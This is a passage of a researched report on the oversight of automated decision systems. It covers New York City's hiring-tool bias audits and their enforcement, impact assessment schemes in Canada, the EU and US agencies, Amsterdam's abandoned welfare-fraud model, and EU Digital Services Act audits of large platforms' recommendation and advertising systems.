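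Vendors and auditors nevertheless drew confident conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version apparently didn't report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

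### When applicants' sex or race is unknown

Many applicants don't state their race or sex. The law lets auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation as long as the summary reports how many were excluded. In the collection, 83 per cent of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and in several, the applicants left out far outnumbered those counted.

To show how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds. Let *x* be the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all of them belonged to the group in question, its true selection rate would lie between

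selected / (applied + *x*) and (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

The lower bound assumes that the tool rejected every unknown applicant, and the upper bound assumes that it advanced them all. Dividing each bound by the most selected group's selection rate gives the bounds on the impact ratio.

The earlier example of 100 men and 100 women could also include 50 applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 50 are women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate is 40 / 150, or 27 per cent. If all 50 are women whom the tool advanced, it is 90 / 150, or 60 per cent. The men's rate is 50 per cent in both cases, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.53 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

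| The 50 applicants of unknown sex | Women's selection rate | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audits | 40% | 0.80 |
| All women, all rejected | 27% | 0.53 |
| All women, all advanced | 60% | 1.20 |
| Half women, with those women all rejected | 32% | 0.64 |
| Half women, with those women all advanced | 52% | 1.04 |

At 1.2 women would be the most selected group, and it would be the men's ratio that fell, to 0.83.

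Among audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70 per cent of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. For very small groups, such as Native Hawaiian applicants, even a little missing data meant the ratio could take almost any value.

Assigning every unknown applicant to a single group is an extreme assumption, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge. It means assuming that everyone who skipped the question was, say, a Black woman, and then, in the next calculation, that the same people were all Asian men. The lowest values also require that the tool rejected every one of them. As a milder alternative, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, as shown in the last two rows of the table. Under this assumption, the share of ratios with a lower bound below 0.8 fell from 70 to 28 per cent.

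The milder assumption may also be wrong, since people who decline to state their race probably differ from those who state it, an inference supported by the paper's interpretation of earlier research. The 70 per cent is best read as the share of ratios that the missing data leaves uncertain, not as an estimate of how many tools are biased.

Auditors could narrow the range with almost no extra work. The employer knows how many of the unknown applicants the tool advanced, even if it doesn't know their demographics. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report that number, which the law doesn't require anyone to publish. If the tool had advanced 20 of the 50 in the example, the women's ratio would lie between 0.62 and 1, with men's rate again held at 50 per cent.

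### How the city enforced the law

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they finished their study. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) and Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describe the audit in detail and agree on the main findings. DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers. Timko and Schmidt have a stake in the subject because they write for DCI, the consultancy behind the duplicated results.

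The city waited for complaints and received only two about these tools in the whole period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. Someone who wants to complain must first suspect that software rejected them, then work out that the law covers it. When the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's information line, three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. One operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer.

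The city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. The city has not confirmed these violations. Part of the reason for the gap is that the city's reviewers had not used their own formal workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied the expertise they lacked.

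The choice of companies may be a bigger weakness than the missed violations. The city took the names from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. It therefore checked employers that had done at least something to comply and left out those that had posted nothing.

In its reply, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mostly on complaints because its resources were limited. An agency that looks only at employers with published audits would struggle to find such evidence. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, set up a process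 for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller identified.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. But according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the department was passive largely by choice.

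Since early 2026 the department has had a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes the department's bigger budget, larger staff and new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In a speech that autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. But the department does not appear to have announced a penalty under Local Law 144 in 2026.

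### What better enforcement could fix

Some of these are failures of the law and its rules, some of the audits, and some of the agency, so they need different remedies.

| Problem | Where it arises | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law covers their tools | Design | A broader definition, or a duty to register tools with the city |
| A low ratio obliges nobody to act | Design | A new legal duty to investigate, repair or withdraw the tool |
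| Pooled data and the median hide an employer's own results | Design | New rules on data and cut-offs |
| Random scores, guessed demographics, wrong comparison groups | Audits | Reviewers who read the audits and reject bad ones |
| Lost complaints and missed violations | Enforcement | Working procedures, expertise and staff |
| Employers withhold finished audits | Design and enforcement | A duty to file every audit with the city, and inspections |

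A more active department could address the fourth and fifth problems, and part of the last, under the existing law. This would produce more accurate audits from more employers. But an employer with an accurate ratio of 0.5 could still post it and keep using the tool. Stricter enforcement might even lead more employers to decide that their tools aren't covered, since that would remain the easiest way to avoid a penalty. The law's design therefore looks like a deeper failure than its enforcement, even though the Comptroller's findings about the department are more embarrassing.

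Federal actions have weakened one defense that the law's supporters could make, that it never had to punish bias itself because a published ratio would alert those who can. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the federal guidelines on unintentional employment discrimination are unconstitutional, as Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Employers with less to fear from federal enforcers might publish bad results more readily, but those results would matter less. The city's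 Commission on Human Rights and private plaintiffs can still act.

Several of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed still thought the law had done some good. One described clients going through something like the stages of grief, first insisting that they must have sent the wrong data and finally accepting that their tool had a problem. Others said the audit gave employees a document to discuss and a sense that they were entitled to a say in how their company used AI. Defenders of documentation would predict this benefit. Some of the auditors had a financial interest, since they sold the same clients broader advice on responsible AI and found it more lucrative than the audits. But the effect is plausible, and it wouldn't show up in a count of published reports.

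It is unknown whether applicants fare any better under the law. Wright and colleagues concluded that null compliance makes it impossible for researchers to tell whether the law is reducing or increasing discrimination. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) now requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. The study may leave out people rejected by a hiring tool, since they never became employees, unless it covers more than its title suggests.

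## Do impact assessments change what governments and companies deploy?

New York City's audits examine hiring tools that are already on the market. An impact assessment usually comes earlier, so it could have more influence on which systems are used on people. Whether it does depends partly on what the law requires after a bad result, and environmental law, where impact assessments began, has taken two different approaches to this.

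### The environmental model

In the 1980s the US Forest Service studied a proposed ski resort at Sandy Butte, in a national forest in Washington State, that threatened a herd of mule deer. Opponents argued that the agency couldn't issue a permit without a complete plan to limit the damage. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled that the National Environmental Policy Act requires an agency to study the harm and discuss ways to reduce it, but not to reduce it. The Court wrote that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole herd.

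California's Environmental Quality Act goes further. A state or local agency may not approve a project with significant environmental effects if feasible alternatives or mitigation measures would substantially lessen them. If serious harm would still remain, the agency can approve the project but must explain in writing which benefits outweigh the harm. It must also monitor the mitigation it requires.

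Even the weaker federal law, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), has changed some projects. Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, found that assessments had influence when environmental specialists inside an agency had allies outside it who could sue. Karkkainen's *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002) describes a less visible effect. An agency has to write a full impact statement, which is slow and expensive, only if a project's effects would be significant, so agencies often modify a project until they can say its effects fall below that threshold. Karkkainen sees value in these changes, but agencies rarely check whether the promised mitigation happened or worked.

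Cashmore and colleagues (2004) reviewed research on environmental assessment in *The interminable issue of effectiveness* and concluded that assessments generally had a modest influence on decisions. That influence is also hard to measure. The resort at Sandy Butte, for example, was never built, but its developers gave up about a decade after the ruling, following a separate dispute over water rights.

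### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has the longest-running national scheme for AI. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that federal departments developed or bought after April 2020. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is covered if it makes or supports administrative decisions, meaning decisions that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include decisions on visas, benefits and government jobs.

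The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026 version) describes an online questionnaire that the responsible department fills in. Its 65 risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, the likely impact and the data, and are worth up to 169 points, including 55 for data and 52 for impact. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as whom the department consulted and whether people can challenge a decision.

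The risk score, as a percentage of 169, places the system in one of four levels. The directive attaches duties to each level, and under its 2023 version the main ones were these:

| Level | Score | Outside peer review | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Not required | The system | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Required | The system | No special approval |
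| III | 51–75% | Required | A person | The head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Required | A person | The Treasury Board |

At every level, departments must consult their lawyers, test the system, monitor its results and give people a way to challenge decisions.

The step from Level II to Level III matters most to the people affected, because a person must make the final decision at Level III and above. Two of the scoring rules can lower a system from Level III to Level II. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. If it doesn't know the answer to a question, under the instructions it chooses the option with the lowest score, which for a risk question is the least risky answer.

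Suppose a benefits system would score 90 points if the department answered every risk question accurately.

| How the department answers | Risk score | Percentage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every answer, has little mitigation | 90 | 53% | III |
| Knows every answer, has at least 62 mitigation points | 76.5 | 45% | II |
| Doesn't know answers worth 8 points, has little mitigation | 82 | 49% | II |

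The second case is defensible if the mitigation works, since a department should get some credit for reducing risk. But *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), a critique of an earlier version of the questionnaire, found that the mitigation questions asked only whether the department had documented processes for handling unexpected effects. To the extent that this is still true, paperwork can remove the requirement for a human decision. The third case is harder to defend, because a department that knows less about its system can end up with fewer duties.

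The same critique examined a completed assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. It found little discussion of why the tool might cause harm, and a series of yes-or-no questions with no room to elaborate, such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?" The Secretariat has since added questions. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed asking whether departments had tested performance for people of different races, ages, genders and disabilities, and whether any variable could stand in for a protected characteristic. The 2026 questionnaire covers performance for clients with a range of identity factors.

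### Who checks the answers?

A department should complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before it puts the system into use. The Secretariat recommends a team with varied expertise and asks departments to have documentary evidence ready on request. The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer maintains the questionnaire and oversees compliance. Peer reviewers give a second opinion, but under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department that commissions the review finds and selects them.

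The scheme has become more open. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* noted that departments didn't have to publish peer reviews and that the deadline for releasing assessments was unclear. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), amendments in 2023 required departments to publish both the assessment and the findings of the peer review before launch. Five years after the directive took effect, the fourth review proposed that a senior official sign a report confirming compliance, and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary of these reports. The stated goal was to "increase and verify" compliance.

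Few assessments have appeared. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one, which the Treasury Board itself had written. The newspaper also found that the Department of National Defence had failed to carry out a required assessment. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later counted 18, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) counted 22 by August 2024.

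In November 2025 the government published its first register of federal AI systems, listing 409. Many of the nearly 400 without a published assessment may not have needed one. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that departments use 86 per cent of the registered systems internally, and many of these probably make no decisions about anyone's rights. Others may still be in development or predate the directive. As with hiring tools in New York, outsiders can count the published assessments but can't tell how many systems should have one.

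Published assessments can also miss what matters to the people affected. Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by risk, and it has published its impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The documents emphasised transparency, safeguards and limited impacts. Applicants couldn't tell how the department had judged them, so they pieced together theories from one another's cases. The assessment didn't adequately capture the waiting and uncertainty, which applicants described as harms in themselves.

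People who post about visas on Reddit are probably more frustrated than the average applicant, and the comparison can't show whether the algorithm sorts applications fairly. But it identifies a harm the department could have learned about by asking applicants. None of these studies documents a Canadian system that a department redesigned or abandoned because of its score.

### Europe's fundamental rights impact assessment

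The European Union's AI Act contains a similar duty, which hasn't yet taken effect. *Article 27*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires certain deployers to assess a "high-risk" system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, for most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as education, employment and policing. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It doesn't cover most private employers that use hiring software.

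The deployer must describe:

- how it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer then notifies the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, and submits a completed template. It can rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one the developer wrote. It must update the information when something relevant changes.

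Article 27 doesn't bar a deployer from using a system if the assessment result is bad. It sets no threshold of acceptable harm and doesn't require the authority's approval. Under other parts of the Act, an authority can order corrective measures if a system endangers fundamental rights, so a candid assessment could lead to action, but only if the authority reads it and decides to investigate. In this respect, Article 27 is closer to the federal statute in the Sandy Butte case than to California's.

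Under Article 27, the bank described earlier would have to name the groups affected, such as recent immigrants, but it wouldn't have to test the model on people it had previously turned away. It could therefore describe the risk in general terms without discovering that it was refusing 400 good payers. It also wouldn't have to consult the people affected. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says only that deployers "could" involve relevant stakeholders where appropriate.

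The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027, along with other rules for the listed high-risk uses, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The same amendment lets deployers refer to or copy relevant parts of a data protection assessment instead of rewriting them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This saves work where the two assessments overlap, but it could also carry over weaknesses from the older one, which may have focused on privacy and given little attention to discrimination.

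It is uncertain whether deployers will be able to do the assessment well. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 38 developers, deployers and experts in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. The agency reported in its press release (FRA, 2025) that many people working with high-risk systems did not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. The interviews can't show how common this problem is across Europe. The European Commission says it is preparing guidelines with a template, but the interviews suggest that a template alone won't be enough.

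### What public registers show

Some governments list the algorithms they use in registers, which offer another way to see whether officials carry out assessments. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, and the Netherlands opened a national one in December 2022. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a count of 69 active registers or similar collections worldwide by 2024.

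Nieuwenhuizen's 2024 study of the Dutch register provides some of the best evidence so far. It found that only 5 per cent of the entries included a fundamental rights assessment, and that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Regulators and campaign groups told Nieuwenhuizen that the published information was of limited use to them.

The 95 per cent of systems without a registered assessment may include some that were too trivial to need one and some that officials assessed without adding the assessment to the register. Missing municipalities also bias the 5 per cent figure in an unknown direction, although those that register nothing seem unlikely to be the most diligent assessors.

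Nieuwenhuizen also found that registration had a benefit inside government, because civil servants completing an entry had to ask whether the system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. Nieuwenhuizen called registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". This finding supports Selbst and other defenders of documentation, but it doesn't show how often the questions led anyone to alter a system.

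A register's omissions can matter more than its entries. Cath and Jansen, cited by Peljto and colleagues, found that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers mostly covered uncontroversial administrative tasks and excluded sensitive uses such as predictive policing and welfare fraud detection. Das, Tessono and colleagues found that entries in the Canadian register described technical functions and efficiency but systematically left out the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that staff need to run the systems. They warn that the register could turn accountability into "performative compliance". According to the OECD, the register is an early version that officials assembled from existing sources. Some of these gaps may therefore close.

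### US agencies

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI and complete an impact assessment before deploying it. High-impact AI includes systems that drive decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put these and other minimum practices in place, and must stop using a system that doesn't comply. However, an agency's own chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

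Immigration and Customs Enforcement began using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people by their faces, before finishing the app's impact assessment, Wired reported in January 2026. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory of AI systems listed the app as already in use. The one-year deadline for the assessment had not yet passed, so this may not have broken the rule. But because the app was already deployed, the assessment could only help the agency decide whether to keep using it.

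New York City's own agencies have looser obligations. In 2023 the State Comptroller criticised the "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance at agencies that included the police and the child welfare service. A follow-up, reported in City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), found that the city had only partly carried out the Comptroller's recommendations by April 2026. The city had started a process for assessing risks, but on a "consultative or voluntary basis". It had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report their own.

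An agency with a troubling system can therefore avoid an assessment by not asking for one. The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools. Laws that the City Council passed in 2025 require a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate the risks of agencies' tools and set up a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. City Hall has said the budget includes six positions for it, but hasn't announced anything further about its work.

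### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

The clearest case of a government abandoning an AI system after assessing it is Amsterdam's. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) reconstructed it in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, part of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

Caseworkers chose which welfare applications to investigate, and many of their investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a better way to choose, so its developers built a model called Smart Check to flag suspicious applications for the caseworkers. Dutch officials had reason to be careful, because in the childcare benefits scandal the national tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and one of its risk models had used nationality.

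Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The city consulted outside experts and its Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the project, but the city continued with it.

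Before using the model, the developers checked whether it wrongly flagged innocent applicants from some groups more often than those from others. It wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often, even though it had no access to nationality. In response, the developers changed how much weight the model gave to different cases in its training data. When they tested it again, most of the difference had gone.

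The assessment would have looked good on paper even without a pilot, since the city had explained its choices, consulted critics, and found and corrected a bias. The city then piloted the corrected model on real applications for about three months in 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, without being better at finding applications that deserved investigation. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for welfare, ended the project.

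The pilot covered only about 1,600 applications, so chance may explain part of the change in who was wrongly flagged. But the model had also failed at its main purpose of targeting investigations better, which made the decision easier. It is less clear what the city would have done with a model that caught more fraud but treated women worse.

The written safeguards improved the model, but the project ended because the pilot measured the model's effects on real applicants and an official with the power to end the project was willing to do so. When the Participation Council objected, it had neither that power nor the pilot's results. After the decision, caseworkers went back to choosing applications themselves, so applicants avoided the model's errors but were still exposed to the caseworkers' errors.

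### Projects that leave no trace

Amsterdam's case is public because the city kept thorough records and gave journalists access to them. Other organisations may have dropped or repaired systems after an assessment without telling anyone, since a company has little reason to announce that it nearly launched a discriminatory product. Some teams may also never propose a risky system because they know they would have to assess it. If either is true, published evidence understates the effect of assessments.

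Publication rules hide some of these changes. Canadian departments complete one assessment at the design stage and another before launch, but are only required to publish the final one. If a redesign between the two lowers a system's score, readers can't tell that it was once higher. If the department cancels the project, they may see nothing. Registers can have the same gap. Peljto and colleagues describe a proposal for a German national register that would exclude systems still in planning or development, so a system that officials rejected before launch would never appear. The Dutch register accepts entries for such systems but doesn't require them.

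Researchers can also overestimate the influence of assessments. When a government cancels a software project because of cost, delays or a change of minister, an official might prefer to credit a careful assessment. Dated drafts and minutes would help researchers tell whether the assessment affected the decision.

Canada could reveal part of this by publishing both versions of each assessment. With enough assessments, researchers could also check whether an unusual number score just below 50 per cent, the line between Levels II and III. That would suggest that departments respond to the threshold, as US agencies do when they modify projects to avoid a full environmental study. Comparing the two versions would then help show whether departments had changed their systems or only their answers.

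## Do the yearly audits of large online platforms test how the platforms behave?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large online platforms to assess their own risks every year and pay an outside auditor to judge whether they have complied with the law. This is stricter than the rules in Canada, where departments pick their own peer reviewers, or the EU's AI Act, which will let deployers assess themselves. DSA auditors have a legal right to the platforms' data, so their audits could measure how recommendation algorithms and advertising systems affect users.

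### From risk assessment to public reply

The duties apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission's list includes Facebook, TikTok, X, AliExpress and Pornhub. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Each year runs through the same steps:

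1. The platform assesses the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, elections and fundamental rights (Article 34).
2. It takes measures to reduce those risks (Article 35).
3. An independent auditor examines whether it has met these and its other duties under the Act (Article 37).
4. The auditor gives an opinion on each duty, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor recommends changes.
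5. The platform replies in an "audit implementation report", in which it describes what it will change or justifies changing nothing.
6. The platform publishes all three documents, without the confidential parts.

The Commission can investigate a platform at any time and fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The first audits came out in late 2024. The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 (Albert 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). FTI Consulting audited X.

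Auditors must gather enough evidence to reach a "reasonable level of assurance", an accounting term for high but not absolute confidence. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Commission's detailed rules apply this term to a platform's controls, meaning its internal procedures for managing risk. An auditor can therefore be confident that a platform has a procedure for protecting teenagers without measuring what teenagers see. The rules also allow measurements and experiments on algorithms, but they require auditors to test algorithms only when other evidence leaves "reasonable doubts".

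### How the first auditors examined algorithms

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, studied four of the first audit reports: EY's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's on TikTok. They chose three duties that auditors can hardly verify from documents alone. Platforms must let users change how recommendations work and must offer an option without profiling (Articles 27 and 38). They must not show minors advertising based on profiling (Article 28(2)). They also must not let advertisers target people through profiling based on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions (Article 26(3)).

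| | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Couldn't get enough evidence that the settings worked throughout the year |
| Minors | Reported validating how YouTube separates minors from adults, without giving a method or error rate | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because the Commission was investigating |
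| Sensitive data in advertising | Checked that advertisers can't select sensitive categories | Noted that advertisers are contractually responsible for the data they use | Tested that the system blocks advertisements containing forbidden keywords |

The study doesn't count how often auditors relied on documents, interviews or tests, and the reports are too vague to count this reliably. Only two of the table's nine entries, those on YouTube's settings and TikTok's keywords, clearly describe a test of how a system responded. Both tests were narrow. EY found that YouTube's settings had an effect but didn't report its size. TikTok's keyword filter could work perfectly and an advertiser could still reach people with an illness through their viewing habits.

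Comparing the audit opinions tells a reader more about the auditors than about the platforms. KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it said it lacked evidence, while the auditors of YouTube and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave positive ones on similar or thinner evidence.

Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, so confidential annexes may describe better tests. They recommend automated methods for testing platforms, and they also develop such methods themselves. Their sample leaves out FTI's audit of X, which was more demanding. But Holznagel read most of the first reports and reached a similar judgement in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). EY stated in its report on YouTube that it gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in other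 reports.

EY also let Meta define the law's ambiguous terms, much as Google's privacy assessor measured Google against Google's own goals. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook's feed without profiling was "non-sticky", meaning that the user's choice of it didn't last. EY didn't address this problem, which an auditor could have found with a phone and a test account.

The reports did reveal some of the platforms' own standards, which regulators and campaigners can now at least debate. Facebook, for instance, starts to restrict people who repeatedly post illegal content only after seven violations in a year, and then blocks them for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient.

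### Advertising to teenagers on TikTok

A direct test of the ban on profiled advertising to minors supports the official audits on what the law literally requires, but reveals a large gap outside those literal terms. In December 2025, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues ran automated TikTok accounts that posed as users in Germany (*The DSA's Blind Spot*, 2026). They paired each account aged 16 or 17 with one aged 20 or 21 that had the same gender and the same interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. The accounts browsed for an hour a day for ten days, watching and liking videos that matched their interest and skipping the rest.

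They saw 7,095 videos, and an AI model classified 1,346 of them as advertising. The researchers separated advertisements that TikTok is paid to show from videos in which influencers or brands promote products without paying TikTok. The Act's definition of an advertisement covers only the first kind.

| | Advertisements TikTok is paid to show | Share matching the user's interest | Other promotional videos | Share matching the user's interest |
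|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three teenage accounts | 28 | 14% | 237 | 92% |
| Three adult accounts | 515 | 21% | 566 | 80% |

The researchers estimated the effect of profiling by comparing how often a topic appeared for a teenager interested in it and for teenagers with other interests. Among the other promotional videos, 136 of the 148 shown to the teenager interested in beauty (91.9 per cent) were about beauty, compared with 5 of the 89 shown to the two teenagers with different interests (5.6 per cent). The profiling effect is the difference, 86.3 percentage points. It was between 84 and 93 points for all three teenagers, compared with 10 to 16 points for the paid advertisements that adults saw.

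The researchers conclude that TikTok complies with the ban. The evidence is good but limited, because the teenagers saw few paid advertisements. The gaming account saw only seven, three of them about gaming. The conclusion is consistent with KPMG's later review of all the audits, which found that no platform received a negative opinion on this duty in the first year.

TikTok's feed shows more make-up videos to someone who likes them, and many make-up videos promote products. Adults' feeds worked in much the same way. The high figures for other promotional videos therefore don't show that TikTok deliberately targets teenagers with hidden advertising. But a 16-year-old still sees a stream of personalised advertising, and creators had labelled only 14 of the 237 promotional videos as such. TikTok meets its own labelling duty by giving creators a labelling tool, whether or not they use it.

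An auditor who checked only the advertising ban would therefore be right to pass TikTok, but would miss most of the advertising that teenagers see. The duty to assess systemic risks is broader, and DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* points out that it can cover paid influencer content, for example because of its effects on minors. But KPMG gave no opinion on how TikTok assessed and reduced those risks in the first year, because the Commission was investigating.

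The study used only six accounts in one country, and real teenagers have more than one interest. The model also misclassified about one video in ten, although errors on that scale couldn't explain gaps of 80 points or more. A more important limit is that each account's registered age matched the age of the user it simulated. Neither this study nor EY's audit of Meta tested what happens when a 14-year-old registers as an adult.

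### The code behind X's feed

X has published much of the code for its recommendation system, so it is possible to test how much an outsider can learn by reading it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the 2025 release, about 615,000 lines of code. They started with the code that assembles a user's "For You" feed and traced each decision back to the data and models behind it.

They found 13 places where code in use depends on something X didn't release. The biggest omission is the model that predicts whether a user will like, share or reply to a post. X combines these predictions into a score using 30 weights, all set to zero in the public code because X supplies the real values separately. Other published values may differ from those X uses. By default, a reply from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 per cent, of its score, but X can override both factors.

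X's ranking code from 2023 multiplied the scores of authors who had paid for a blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Those boosts no longer run, but the ranking model still receives the author's verification status, and nobody outside X can tell how much it counts. The released code can also use X's language model, Grok, to label posts as politically left, right or neutral and log how many of each a user saw. According to a comment in the code, the label doesn't affect recommendations, and the released code is consistent with that. But outsiders can't tell from the code whether the logs are used for advertising, where the Act restricts the use of political opinions.

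Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to settings in old code that no longer runs. Someone who searched the release without checking which parts were active could have reported features that X had already dropped.

Bekavac and Mayer studied published code, so their work can't establish how X's live system treats anyone. They didn't examine the rewritten version that X released in January 2026. Their findings also don't contradict the official opinions. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found no negative opinions on recommendation systems at any platform in the second year, but many comments that platforms explain too little about how they weight different factors. The official auditors are entitled to ask for the missing weights and could have used them to measure how much a blue checkmark affects recommendations.

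### Negative opinions and what platforms did next

In the first year, FTI was the only auditor to give a negative opinion on how a platform assessed and reduced systemic risks. It found that X hadn't properly analysed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but couldn't produce it. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but limiting their reach. FTI objected that X treated this policy only as a safeguard, when it could also create risks. Most of the evidence for these findings came from X's documents, or the lack of them, which shows that even a critical audit can be largely documentary.

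X refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk. It cited the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required and the chance that the Commission would disagree with its auditor, FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold conclusions on duties that the Commission is investigating, and BDO did so for X. Of the 19 platforms with two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. The timing of X's change makes it doubtful that the aim was to protect the auditor's independence, though Albert acknowledges that regular rotation can do that.

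Opinions improved across the 23 services audited in the second year, according to KPMG, which is itself TikTok's auditor.

| Opinions on individual duties | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
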